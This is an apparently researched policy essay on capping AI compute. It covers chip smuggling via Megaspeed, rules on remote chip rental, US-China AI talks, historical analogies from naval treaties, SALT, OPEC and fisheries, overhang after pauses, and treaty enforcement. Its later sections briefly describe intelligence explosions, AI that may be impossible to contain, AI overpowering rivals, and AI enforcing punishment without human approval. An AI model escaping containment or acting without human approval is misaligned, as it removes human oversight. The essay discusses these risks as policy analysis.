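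A moratorium would help China less in hardware than in models, at least at first. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If US capacity stopped growing and China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need a little over two years to catch up. China might not grow that fast, because it makes far fewer advanced chips than American companies can buy.

Barnett concludes that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so sustained restraint would need international verification. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that acting alone can gain about a year, while an international agreement might gain years or decades.

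### Smuggled chips

Chip controls extend the time available for restraint only if they keep chips from the rival. On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China through smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that Nvidia has developed software to detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

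The most important number is how many chips went to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore suspected of diverting them to China. Senators repeatedly asked Huang for it when he testified, but he gave no clear answer and said that he had not known of any diversion at the time. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the company's history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

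In October 2023 the United States blocked AI chip sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later a newly created Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because the buyer was officially Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal list of forbidden customers in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other companies.

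A billion dollars buys roughly 32,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, and those chips could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Matching Grok 4's training run in the same time would take about 145,000 chips, or $4.5 billion. A company with billions of dollars to spend can therefore buy enough hardware to matter at the frontier. But nobody has publicly established how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China, and chips scattered among many buyers would be much less useful for a large run.

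McGuire also points out that US rules don't prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. Megaspeed's suppliers may have included Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Companies can get around a rule based on where a company is registered by registering a new one elsewhere.

### Rented chips

Chinese developers can use American chips without smuggling them if they can rent them abroad. Senator Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop such arrangements from getting around the limits on shipments.

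The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

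At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about 50 years to match Grok 4's training run. A Chinese developer could rent slightly fewer at each of many sites, but it would need about 190 sites to finish such a run in 100 days. The rule also counts the combined capacity of sites that work together as a unified whole, so linking them for one training run could trigger the licence requirement. The threshold is low enough to block frontier training this way if officials can enforce it.

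Enforcement is the weaker part because the requirement depends on what the seller knows about the final customer, which can be hard to establish, as the Megaspeed case shows. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't risk "future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that needs new chips more than one that can manage with its existing ones.

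Congress may soon tighten the controls further. McGuire expects it to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would limit China's access to chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act could matter more over time, because licences for Nvidia's chips and rules on renting them don't affect chips that China makes itself. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect tighter controls to push their country's companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls will gain time but leave the United States with less influence over China's chip supply later.

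### Was compute on the agenda in the US-China talks?

No public account of the Trump-Xi meetings in September and November 2026 mentions talks on a joint limit on compute. Chips came up as part of a dispute over US export controls.

In September, at a summit in Washington, the US and China created a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term they agreed to use for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

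Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that minimum guardrails were valuable but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance reports. He also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these statements or agreements commits either country to slowing AI development.

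A joint limit therefore looks unlikely in the near future, though the dialogue could still prepare for one. Shared testing methods would help the two governments agree on which models are dangerous, and an incident channel would give officials practice in sharing bad news. But a limit on compute also requires both countries to declare their chips, which neither has publicly offered to do.

The United States and China would also have to agree on a formula, as companies would. China has little reason to accept equal percentage growth, which would preserve America's sevenfold advantage in compute. American politicians who talk of winning a race would object to equal additions, which Wenger's proposal for a limit in gigawatts could allow. Export controls make agreement harder because China is unlikely to accept a permanent limit while the United States also denies it chips. However, the United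 States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the controls in place, which would rule out that trade.

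## What do past limits on arms and resources show?

No government has yet capped compute, so the nearest evidence comes from limits on battleships, nuclear missiles, oil and fishing boats. In these cases, rival powers agreed on unequal limits and competing producers divided up quotas. The limits on ships, missiles and boats shifted effort to whatever the rules didn't cover, while oil producers more often exceeded their quotas.

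### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battle fleets they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with few exceptions the signatories could not start building any for ten years.

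| | Capital ship cap (tons) | Tonnage given up | Heavy cruisers allowed from 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 771,000 | 18 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 591,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 415,000 | 12 |
| France, Italy | 175,000 each | – | No limit |

Michael Krepon's figures for the tonnage given up, in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), add up to almost 1.8 million tons. That is more than the 1.4 million tons the three largest navies kept, although much of the tonnage given up was unfinished or existed only on paper. The treaty named the ships each country could keep. Countries had six months to remove the guns and other fighting equipment from most of the others, and another year to finish scrapping them. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's tables of named ships in the notes to their draft AI agreement.

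No inspectors checked compliance. Each government told the others the size of every new capital ship and when work on it began and ended. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, but a few thousand extra tons were easier to conceal. Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons against a limit of 10,000, and battleships of more than 40,000 tons, while reporting that both were legal. Other navies exploited the definitions. Official tonnage left out reserve boiler water, so British designers used that water to strengthen the torpedo protection of two new battleships.

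The larger gap was in smaller warships. The treaty limited them to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. By 1925 a newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past was predicting a new race in ships of this class. France and Japan built cruisers and long-range submarines to make up for their inferiority in battleships, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*. Japan also modernized its old battleships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection per ship against aircraft and submarines. Japan started with these additions and rebuilt the ships radically in the 1930s, though their dated designs limited how much they could be improved.

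In 1930 the three largest navies extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Their London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also prolonged the pause on new battleships until the end of 1936. In a speech preserved in Papers Past, Britain's naval minister told Parliament that the United States had planned 23 heavy cruisers but would now finish no more than 15 before 1936. Japan kept its 60% ratio in heavy cruisers but won equality in submarines and about 70% of American tonnage across all the newly limited classes. France and Italy did not accept the new limits.

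Krepon seems too harsh in calling the ten-year pause "a fiction" on the grounds that competition moved to cruisers and submarines. A cruiser with 8-inch guns was a poor substitute for a battleship with 16-inch guns, and the three largest navies together started only two new battleships between the signing and the end of 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) treats the interwar treaties as an example of how arms control at sea can benefit both sides.

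A more serious doubt is whether the treaty caused the cuts. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty formalized decisions governments had already made. Britain was cutting its naval budget, Congress wanted to save money, and Japan's navy minister said there was no chance of building the planned fleet. On this view, a compute cap would be easiest to sign when it would have the least effect, because investors would already have stopped paying for data centers.

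Costlow also explains why Japan accepted a smaller share. Its navy considered 70% of American strength the minimum, but its leaders knew that the United States could outbuild them by far more than the treaty's ratio. China might likewise accept an unequal cap on compute if it expected the gap to widen without one.

Nationalist officers in Japan also resented the unequal ratios and never accepted them. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Its ambassador's message named ending the ratio system as a basic aim (Saito, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). The US Secretary of State conceded in reply that any nation may decline to renew a treaty (Hull 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*). The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship more than 80% heavier than the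 old limit allowed.

Costlow blames the naval treaties for some of the American weakness that tempted Japan to attack in 1941, saying Congress delayed building new ships because it expected further limits. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, instead blamed Congress, the president and public opinion. In 1936 the United States was far below its permitted strength and did not plan to reach it until 1942, so the limits themselves were not holding it back.

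### Missile launchers, 1972

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year freeze on nuclear missile launchers. The United States could keep its 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement also limited launch tubes on submarines. It did not limit warheads, and the United States had already begun to deploy missiles that could each hit several targets.

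The table compares an American force with one warhead per missile to the force of the late 1970s. It assumes ten warheads on each Poseidon submarine missile, a typical load, and counts the three warheads on each older Polaris missile as one because they were all aimed at the same target.

| US force | Launchers | Warheads at one per missile | Warheads in the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 1,054 | 1,054 | About 2,150 |
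| Submarine | 656 | 656 | About 5,100 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | About 7,300 |

The number of warheads more than quadrupled while the number of launchers stayed the same. The United States had left multiple warheads per missile unrestricted partly because it was ahead in them, but its lead on land lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union started later but had bigger missiles, some of which carried ten warheads. By the mid-1980s it had about 6,400 warheads on 1,400 land-based launchers.

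The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites and other remote monitoring, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. From satellite images, they could count silos and observe submarines being built, but they could not tell how many warheads a missile carried. Radio signals from test flights helped show how many warheads a type of missile could release. SALT II, signed in 1979, therefore counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them.

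The US Senate never ratified SALT II. START I, signed in 1991, cut each side's warheads to at most 6,000 and let inspectors examine missiles in person. It had taken 19 years to move from limiting launchers to limiting warheads. New START, the last treaty in the series, expired in February 2026.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems did. It sees in this history some reason for optimism about verifying AI treaties, but only for AI development that needs a great deal of compute. SALT I shows that accurate verification is not enough. The American and Soviet governments could count launchers well and broadly kept to the limits, yet a decade later each could aim far more warheads at the other.

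### Oil quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) introduced formal production quotas in 1982. The quotas limit how many barrels each member may produce per day, with the aim of keeping prices high. Antitrust law would generally forbid private companies to do this together. Members decide by consensus, so each has an effective veto. Outside observers estimate how much each country pumps, but OPEC cannot fine a member that exceeds its quota.

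Each member of a cartel gains by selling a little more while the others hold back, just as an AI company would gain by building more than it had agreed to. Suppose that a 1% rise in world supply lowers the price by 5%. If a country with 3% of the market raises output by 10%, the price falls by 1.5% and its revenue rises by about 8%. If a country with 12% does the same, the price falls by 6% and its revenue rises by only about 3%. The largest producer therefore gets the smallest percentage gain from cheating, and it loses the most money when others cheat because it sells the most.

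Statistical studies confirm that cheating is common among OPEC members. *All Time Cheaters Versus Cheaters in Distress*, by Dibooglu and AlGudhea, found that after price changes of typical size, most members eventually exceed their quotas whether prices rose or fell. *OPEC and the Oil Market* (Nazer and Pescatori, 2022) found that members' compliance has also fluctuated strongly over time.

Saudi Arabia's behavior only partly fits the simple example. In the early 1980s it cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 3 million to support the price while other OPEC members overproduced. In late 1985 it gave up and raised production, and prices fell by more than half within months. This punished the overproducers, but the low price hurt Saudi Arabia too.

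But Parnes (2019), in *Heterogeneous noncompliance with OPEC's oil production cuts*, finds that Saudi Arabia was among the members that broke quotas more often and by larger amounts. Of the ten countries studied, the three largest producers and four small ones tended to offset what the others did, while the three mid-sized producers complied better and moved together. A country may exceed its quota to make up for its partners' shortfalls without undermining the group, so counting violations can exaggerate the damage. *Analysis of Saudi Arabia's Behavior within OPEC and the World Oil Market* finds a consistent pattern in Saudi exports after separating normal periods from supply interruptions.

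Economists disagree about how much OPEC's quotas achieve. The Cato Institute calls OPEC more of a political club than an effective cartel, partly because nobody enforces the quotas. Other research finds strong signs of cooperation. It is hard to tell collusion from competition with the available data on costs and demand. OPEC has survived decades of cheating on quotas, although Qatar left in 2019 and Angola left in 2024 after a dispute over its quota.

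### Fishing fleets

To protect fish stocks, governments have often limited the number of boats, their tonnage or their engine power. Under current European Union rules, an owner can add a vessel to the fleet only if at least as much capacity leaves it. Officials check registers and engine certificates, but an owner can tune an engine to deliver more power than its certificate shows.

Even honest owners buy better sonar, satellite navigation and nets. Fleet managers usually ignore this "technological creep", but researchers at the University of British Columbia estimate that it increases a boat's ability to catch fish by 2% a year, so a generation later ten boats have the fishing power that 20 had before. Another common estimate is about 3%. At that rate, if a government cuts its fleet by 2% a year, fishing power still grows by about 1% a year.

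European fishing fleets now comply with their capacity limits, and some fish stocks have recovered since a 2013 reform, but overcapacity remains a problem. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization warns that capacity is an incomplete measure because it leaves out how much owners use their boats. Many governments therefore limit the catch directly. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on capability, which is much harder to measure than a catch.

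### How a compute limit compares

The same routes around a limit exist for compute:

| Case | What the rule limited | What grew instead | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | Battleship tonnage | Cruisers and submarines | Many small linked sites under a cap on large ones |
| SALT I | Missile launchers | Warheads per missile | Better chips under a cap on megawatts |
| OPEC | Barrels per day | Unauthorized production | R&D reported as inference under a quota |
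| Fishing fleets | Boats and engine power | Equipment on each boat | Better methods under a cap on FLOP |

**Visibility.** Satellites can find large data centers, as they can missile silos, but cannot see what is inside. If compute per megawatt keeps growing 40% a year, a site with a fixed power supply will have ten times the compute in about seven years, much as one missile came to carry ten warheads. Inspecting the inside is harder to negotiate. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the basic trade-off that evidence of compliance can also expose weaknesses for a rival to exploit. Reporting a battleship's dimensions gave away little, but records of what chips compute could reveal a company's best methods.

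The naval case suggests that the effect of a limit depends on how good the available substitutes are, not just on whether they exist. Cruisers were poor substitutes for battleships, while adding warheads to a missile provided much of the benefit of building more missiles. For AI, small experiments cannot fully replace a frontier training run, but research agents that use only inference might come close. A limit on all of a developer's R&D compute resembles the 1930 naval treaty, which covered most kinds of warship, while a cap on single training runs is more like the narrower 1922 treaty.

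SALT I had two parties, the Washington Naval Treaty five and OPEC about a dozen, while fishing rules bind thousands of boat owners. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that arms control becomes harder to sustain when more actors can obtain a technology and when one defection gives others a reason to defect. A compute cap near today's frontier would directly constrain only a few companies, mostly in two countries. A very low cap would affect far more owners of computing hardware, making it more like fisheries policy.

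Countries that don't accept a limit can undermine it for those that do. The 1930 London Naval Treaty had an "escalator clause" that let a member build more if a country outside the limits did. The other members could then expand in proportion. A similar clause in a compute agreement would make joining safer, but a buildout by one outside country could then raise the limits for every member.

A country that left the naval treaties gained little at first, because it still had to build the ships. Japan gave two years' notice and then took about four more to build the *Yamato*, so its rivals had time to respond. A limit on data center construction would also give rivals some time, but a quota on R&D compute would give them almost none, because the chips would already be in place. Among oil producers, the largest member punishes cheats by flooding the market. The equivalent for AI would be racing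 to build it, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is how fast the technology improves. Fishing boats become 2% to 3.2% more effective each year, so they take roughly 35 to 55 years to become three times as effective. By one of the lower common estimates, AI methods improve that much in about a year. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. An AI agreement could not wait that long to revise its limits, because a threefold annual improvement over eight years would reduce the compute needed for a given capability about 6,500-fold, before counting better chips.

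Compute also has many more uses than weapons do. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, the US think tank where Costlow works, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over inputs such as chips, energy and talent. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to compute caps, which limit one of those inputs without counting AI systems. But it does identify a real drawback, because a country that limits data centers gives up revenue and useful services, whereas governments saved money when they scrapped battleships.

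A battleship cannot be copied as a trained model can, so a government that scrapped one could be sure it would not reappear elsewhere. Oil producers can quickly tell from the market price whether restraint is working, but companies that slowed AI to reduce the risk of a catastrophe might never learn whether they had prevented one.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give these precedents. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some experts find the nuclear comparison useful while others think it distracts from what is new about AI. An article in the online defense publication War on the Rocks takes a middle position. It uses arms control research to work out what inspectors need to see and what secrets they might learn, but does not assume that AI rivals have the same interests as nuclear rivals. It adds that verification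 cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

Restraint could be easier with AI than it was with battleships, because a government that believed it might lose control of its own AI would have a reason to slow down even if its rival did not. Navies had no reason to fear their own battleships, so they gave them up only if their rivals did too. The strength of this reason depends on how firmly a government holds that belief, and the US and Chinese governments have not publicly adopted it as a basis for limiting compute.

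## When should a limit start, and what happens when it ends?

The limits on battleships could last more than a decade because ships improved slowly. But AI chips and methods improve so fast that developers under a limit would soon be able to train far better models than it allowed. This unused potential is called an overhang. If developers use it all at once when the limit ends, society may have less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities than it would have had without a limit.

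### How an overhang builds

Suppose a government temporarily bans larger training runs. Chip factories keep working, so the same budget buys a bigger run each month. Researchers keep improving methods through small experiments, so each FLOP achieves more. When the ban ends, developers can use both gains at once, and investors may pay for an even larger run because it promises a bigger improvement. felipecalerof argues that capability would then rise faster than it would have without the ban, until developers had made up much of the progress they lost.

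The table gives an example of a six-month pause. It measures capability in months of ordinary progress. Each month multiplies effective compute by 1.18, which compounds to 7.5-fold over a year. The example assumes that preparation is most useful between levels 3 and 9, and that developers who catch up take six months.

| Policy | Level at month 6 | Level at month 12 | Level at month 18 | Months between levels 3 and 9 |
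|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Six-month pause, no catch-up | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Six-month pause, full catch-up | 0 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Six-month pause, half catch-up | 0 | 9 | 15 | 4 |
| Cap that rises at half the usual pace | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Without catch-up, the pause delays everything by six months but adds no time in the useful range. With full catch-up, the pause halves the time in that range, and by month 12 capability is where it would have been without the pause. Half catch-up is roughly what would happen if chips kept accumulating but methods did not improve, because hardware accounts for about 45% of the growth in this example.

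The slowly rising cap doubles the time spent in the useful range because it is still in force when capability reaches that range. A six-month pause starting at level 6 would do almost as well, giving 10.5 months in the range even with full catch-up afterwards, but officials would have to know where the range was. felipecalerof therefore thinks the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would have gained little.

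A gradual cap also creates an overhang. By month 18 in the example, developers are nine months behind where they could have been. As the gap grows, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the cap, and each would gain more by doing so. Letting the cap rise reduces some of the incentive to exceed it, which a complete pause can't do.

### A speed limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude

Soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, one proposal called for a worldwide limit on how fast training runs may grow. From 2020 to 2050, the largest run could grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 58%, which means doubling every 18 months. In year Y, the ceiling would be:

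10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP

That gives a limit of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. GPT-4 already exceeded that limit, so the rule would have stopped larger runs until 2029. A run the size of Grok 4's would not be allowed until 2036.

The proposal was modelled on the 2°C target in climate policy, a simple number that governments, companies and researchers could all work towards, so it left open how to measure a run and how to enforce the limit. One objection was that a ceiling below existing models would give their owners a lasting advantage. Another was that the rule should limit yearly gains on a set of benchmarks, so that better methods would count too. If methods improved threefold a year, effective compute would still grow 4.8-fold a year under the 0.2 limit, compared with 7.5-fold in the example above.

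The limit on training runs would rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, so that permitted runs would slowly catch up with the available hardware. But companies have been adding AI chips much faster than that. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the gap between what companies could train and what the rule allowed would widen tenfold in five years.

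### Is rapid catch-up always worse?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is more favorable to some pauses. It models an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms human experts at almost everything. A laboratory that pauses for 12 months at the start resumes with more chips, so it passes quickly through the later, more dangerous capability levels. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the chance rises because a dangerous AI system stays in use for an extra year.

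Gan's calculation conflicts with felipecalerof's argument because the two rest on different assumptions about how people use the time. In Gan's calculation, people learn nothing, so every extra month near dangerous capabilities only adds exposure. felipecalerof expects useful preparation, but agrees that lingering without preparing could do harm, for instance by giving thieves longer to steal a model.

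The result also depends on the assumption that an advance's danger is proportional to its size, however quickly it happens. Gan acknowledges that catch-up could add risk if the same advance is more dangerous when it happens faster. That seems likely when AI does most of the research, because people would have less time to notice a problem before the next model arrived.

Spare chips can also let a laboratory keep to a slower pace with a smaller share of its compute. If compute doubles every six months, a laboratory whose original path required half its compute could follow the same path a year later with an eighth. It could use the freed compute for safety research or to serve customers. But a company in a race would probably use it to go faster, so the government would need to keep limiting R&D compute after the pause ended.

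### Why the layer matters

If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, developers would have about 16 times as much compute after a three-year ban on large training runs as they had at the start, whereas a three-year freeze on construction would leave them with only the chips they started with. Better methods could accumulate in both cases, though probably more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. A construction freeze would also have to cover chip production, or companies might store chips until it ended.

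Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the AI Futures Project's Plan A lets compute grow. Under the plan, the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 but increase the world's compute about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves its successors, about fivefold. If the deal collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year before the buildout might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start one. The plan adds to the danger by making companies publish even the methods that regulators forbid them to use, since a cheat could adopt them all at once.

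Forethought would first freeze hardware and let methods improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could still add chips, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centers. The main drawback is that gaining capability from better methods is probably more dangerous than gaining it from more compute. Methods also leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do.

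Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but gives several reasons for preferring more hardware. He argues that nobody can uninvent a method, and that a new kind of AI is more likely to defeat existing safety techniques than a larger version of a familiar one. Plentiful chips would also let developers choose a safer design even if it needed ten times as much compute.

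These are good reasons as long as the agreement holds. If it might fail, the value of the extra chips depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race would almost certainly end in disaster would see little added harm in a faster race later. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could cause the one the agreement was meant to stop.

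### Would chips keep piling up?

A long limit could slow hardware progress too. felipecalerof points out that chipmakers improve by producing in volume, so several years of weaker demand would leave them with less experience and less money for new factories. A six-month pause is too short to have this effect, but over five years it could be large. Compute grows 98-fold in five years at 2.5-fold a year, but less than eightfold at 1.5-fold a year.

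Customers may also want every chip that developers stop using for research, which would leave little hardware idle. But that demand would keep the factories busy, which weakens the first argument. A developer could also move chips from customers back to research when the limit ended, though it would lose some revenue. A training pause would therefore probably create a smaller overhang in a depressed market than in today's, where compute is scarce and companies are still expanding.

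A government could also keep a slowly rising cap until progress slowed for other reasons, such as physical limits on the size of a training run. The overhang would then shrink without a jump. felipecalerof mentions this option but sees no guarantee that progress will slow soon.

### When to start

felipecalerof wants the limits to be tightest just before capabilities become dangerous. Safety researchers could then experiment on models similar to the ones they fear, with better AI to help them. For unemployment, the best time would be when job losses begin, because political support for measures such as a basic income would be strongest then. An earlier pause would hold researchers at a level where they could learn less, and would delay the evidence about where the danger starts.

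Researchers would also learn less and less from models at any one capability level, so the limit should let capability rise in small steps. felipecalerof still thinks a complete pause could be right if danger would arrive abruptly or without warning signs, or if preparation would take a very long time.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, which helps explain why they disagree about whether to start now. Some think starting now would clearly be good, while others consider it neutral or only slightly good. All of them support a moderate trial now so that officials can gain experience.

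An early start would mostly add time before the milestone, but the project thinks time afterwards is worth more. Starting early might also use up some of America's lead over China. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognize the milestone only after developers have passed it. Early rules also set a precedent that makes later ones easier to adopt. However, felipecalerof sees a political risk that a government with the power to slow AI might use it when another policy would work better.

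Barnett argues for starting a limit early, before an unknown point of no return. That conflicts with waiting until a limit would be most useful. Researchers would learn the most from models close to those that could automate AI research, and models that could automate it may be impossible to contain once a developer has trained them.

Chip tracking and the other measures that Barnett recommends for now would create no overhang, so governments could adopt them without deciding when to impose a limit. Governments would find it harder to decide how far below the suspected danger to set the first limit. A wide margin prevents useful work and creates a larger overhang, while a narrow one relies on tests that may miss what a model can do.

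### Rules for lifting a limit

A regulator could raise a limit once developers show they can safely manage the next level of capability. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's shared ceiling on capability rises until the mid-2030s, when the United States and China hold AI at the level of top human experts while it helps solve alignment. The plan is meant to finish around 2040, because deals collapse, better chips and methods make secret projects easier, and a hidden 1.5% of the world's compute could become dangerous after a decade or more.

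A domestic regulator could instead cap each company's estimated risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and admits that this is enormous by the standards of other industries. Aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A regulator that caps risk can't also guarantee when the limit will end. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk is about 57 times what the cap allows, and safety research must reduce it before release. With all compute devoted to safety, that would take about 17 months, which is within the 30 months the scenario allows before a rival catches up. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the regulator would have to either let the model exceed the cap or extend the limit past 30 months.

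Nobody has measured that productivity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses a similar model, sets it by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Those figures come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project.

Officials may react too slowly to fast AI progress, so a limit could change automatically. felipecalerof suggests circuit breakers that tighten a limit when a measurement crosses a set value. The measurement could be the growth of a capability index, the share of compute that companies use for their own AI research, or how much AI speeds up that research. A government could instead publish a schedule for the cap in advance and follow it unless officials intervened. Lobbyists would find either rule harder to delay, but companies could try to manipulate the measurements, and a schedule could quickly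 become outdated.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why a pause between rivals may need a restart date. In the model, a country six months behind would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. Because both countries add chips during a mutual pause, a secret project would need only 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other country has to detect cheating and respond, so it must pay for more monitoring.

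Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the paper's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, but if compute doubles every three months instead of six, the period shortens to 10.9 months. The payoffs behind these figures are invented, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the exact lengths. Plan A's top-level pause lasts five years, and it would be easier to sustain if the two countries also limited new chips.

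Plan A would let the United States and China destroy each other's new data centers if the deal collapses, so that both return to roughly the compute they had before it. Kokotajlo describes two methods to 80,000 Hours. Each country's new chips could stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other. Each country could also build its new data centers where the other could seize them with little bloodshed, such as Mongolia for American data centers and Canada for Chinese ones.

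Forethought doubts that a country could detect cheating and destroy the chips within days, which might be all the time it had. Its greatest doubt is whether leaders would choose to. Fear of retaliation discourages the first attack in a nuclear standoff, but here it would discourage the punishment, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own. It might also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry to keep the rival from soon rebuilding. China would have another reason to hesitate, because its compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

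Kokotajlo replies that the loss is intended, because no country should use this power over an ordinary trade dispute. A government that expected a rival's AI to overpower it would accept the loss. Kokotajlo concedes that governments might not act if the rival had a plausible but mistaken argument that its AI was safe. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the punishment without human approval, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. The AI Futures Project considers such a mechanism less important for a purely American limit, which would probably last only about a year and leave fewer spare chips.
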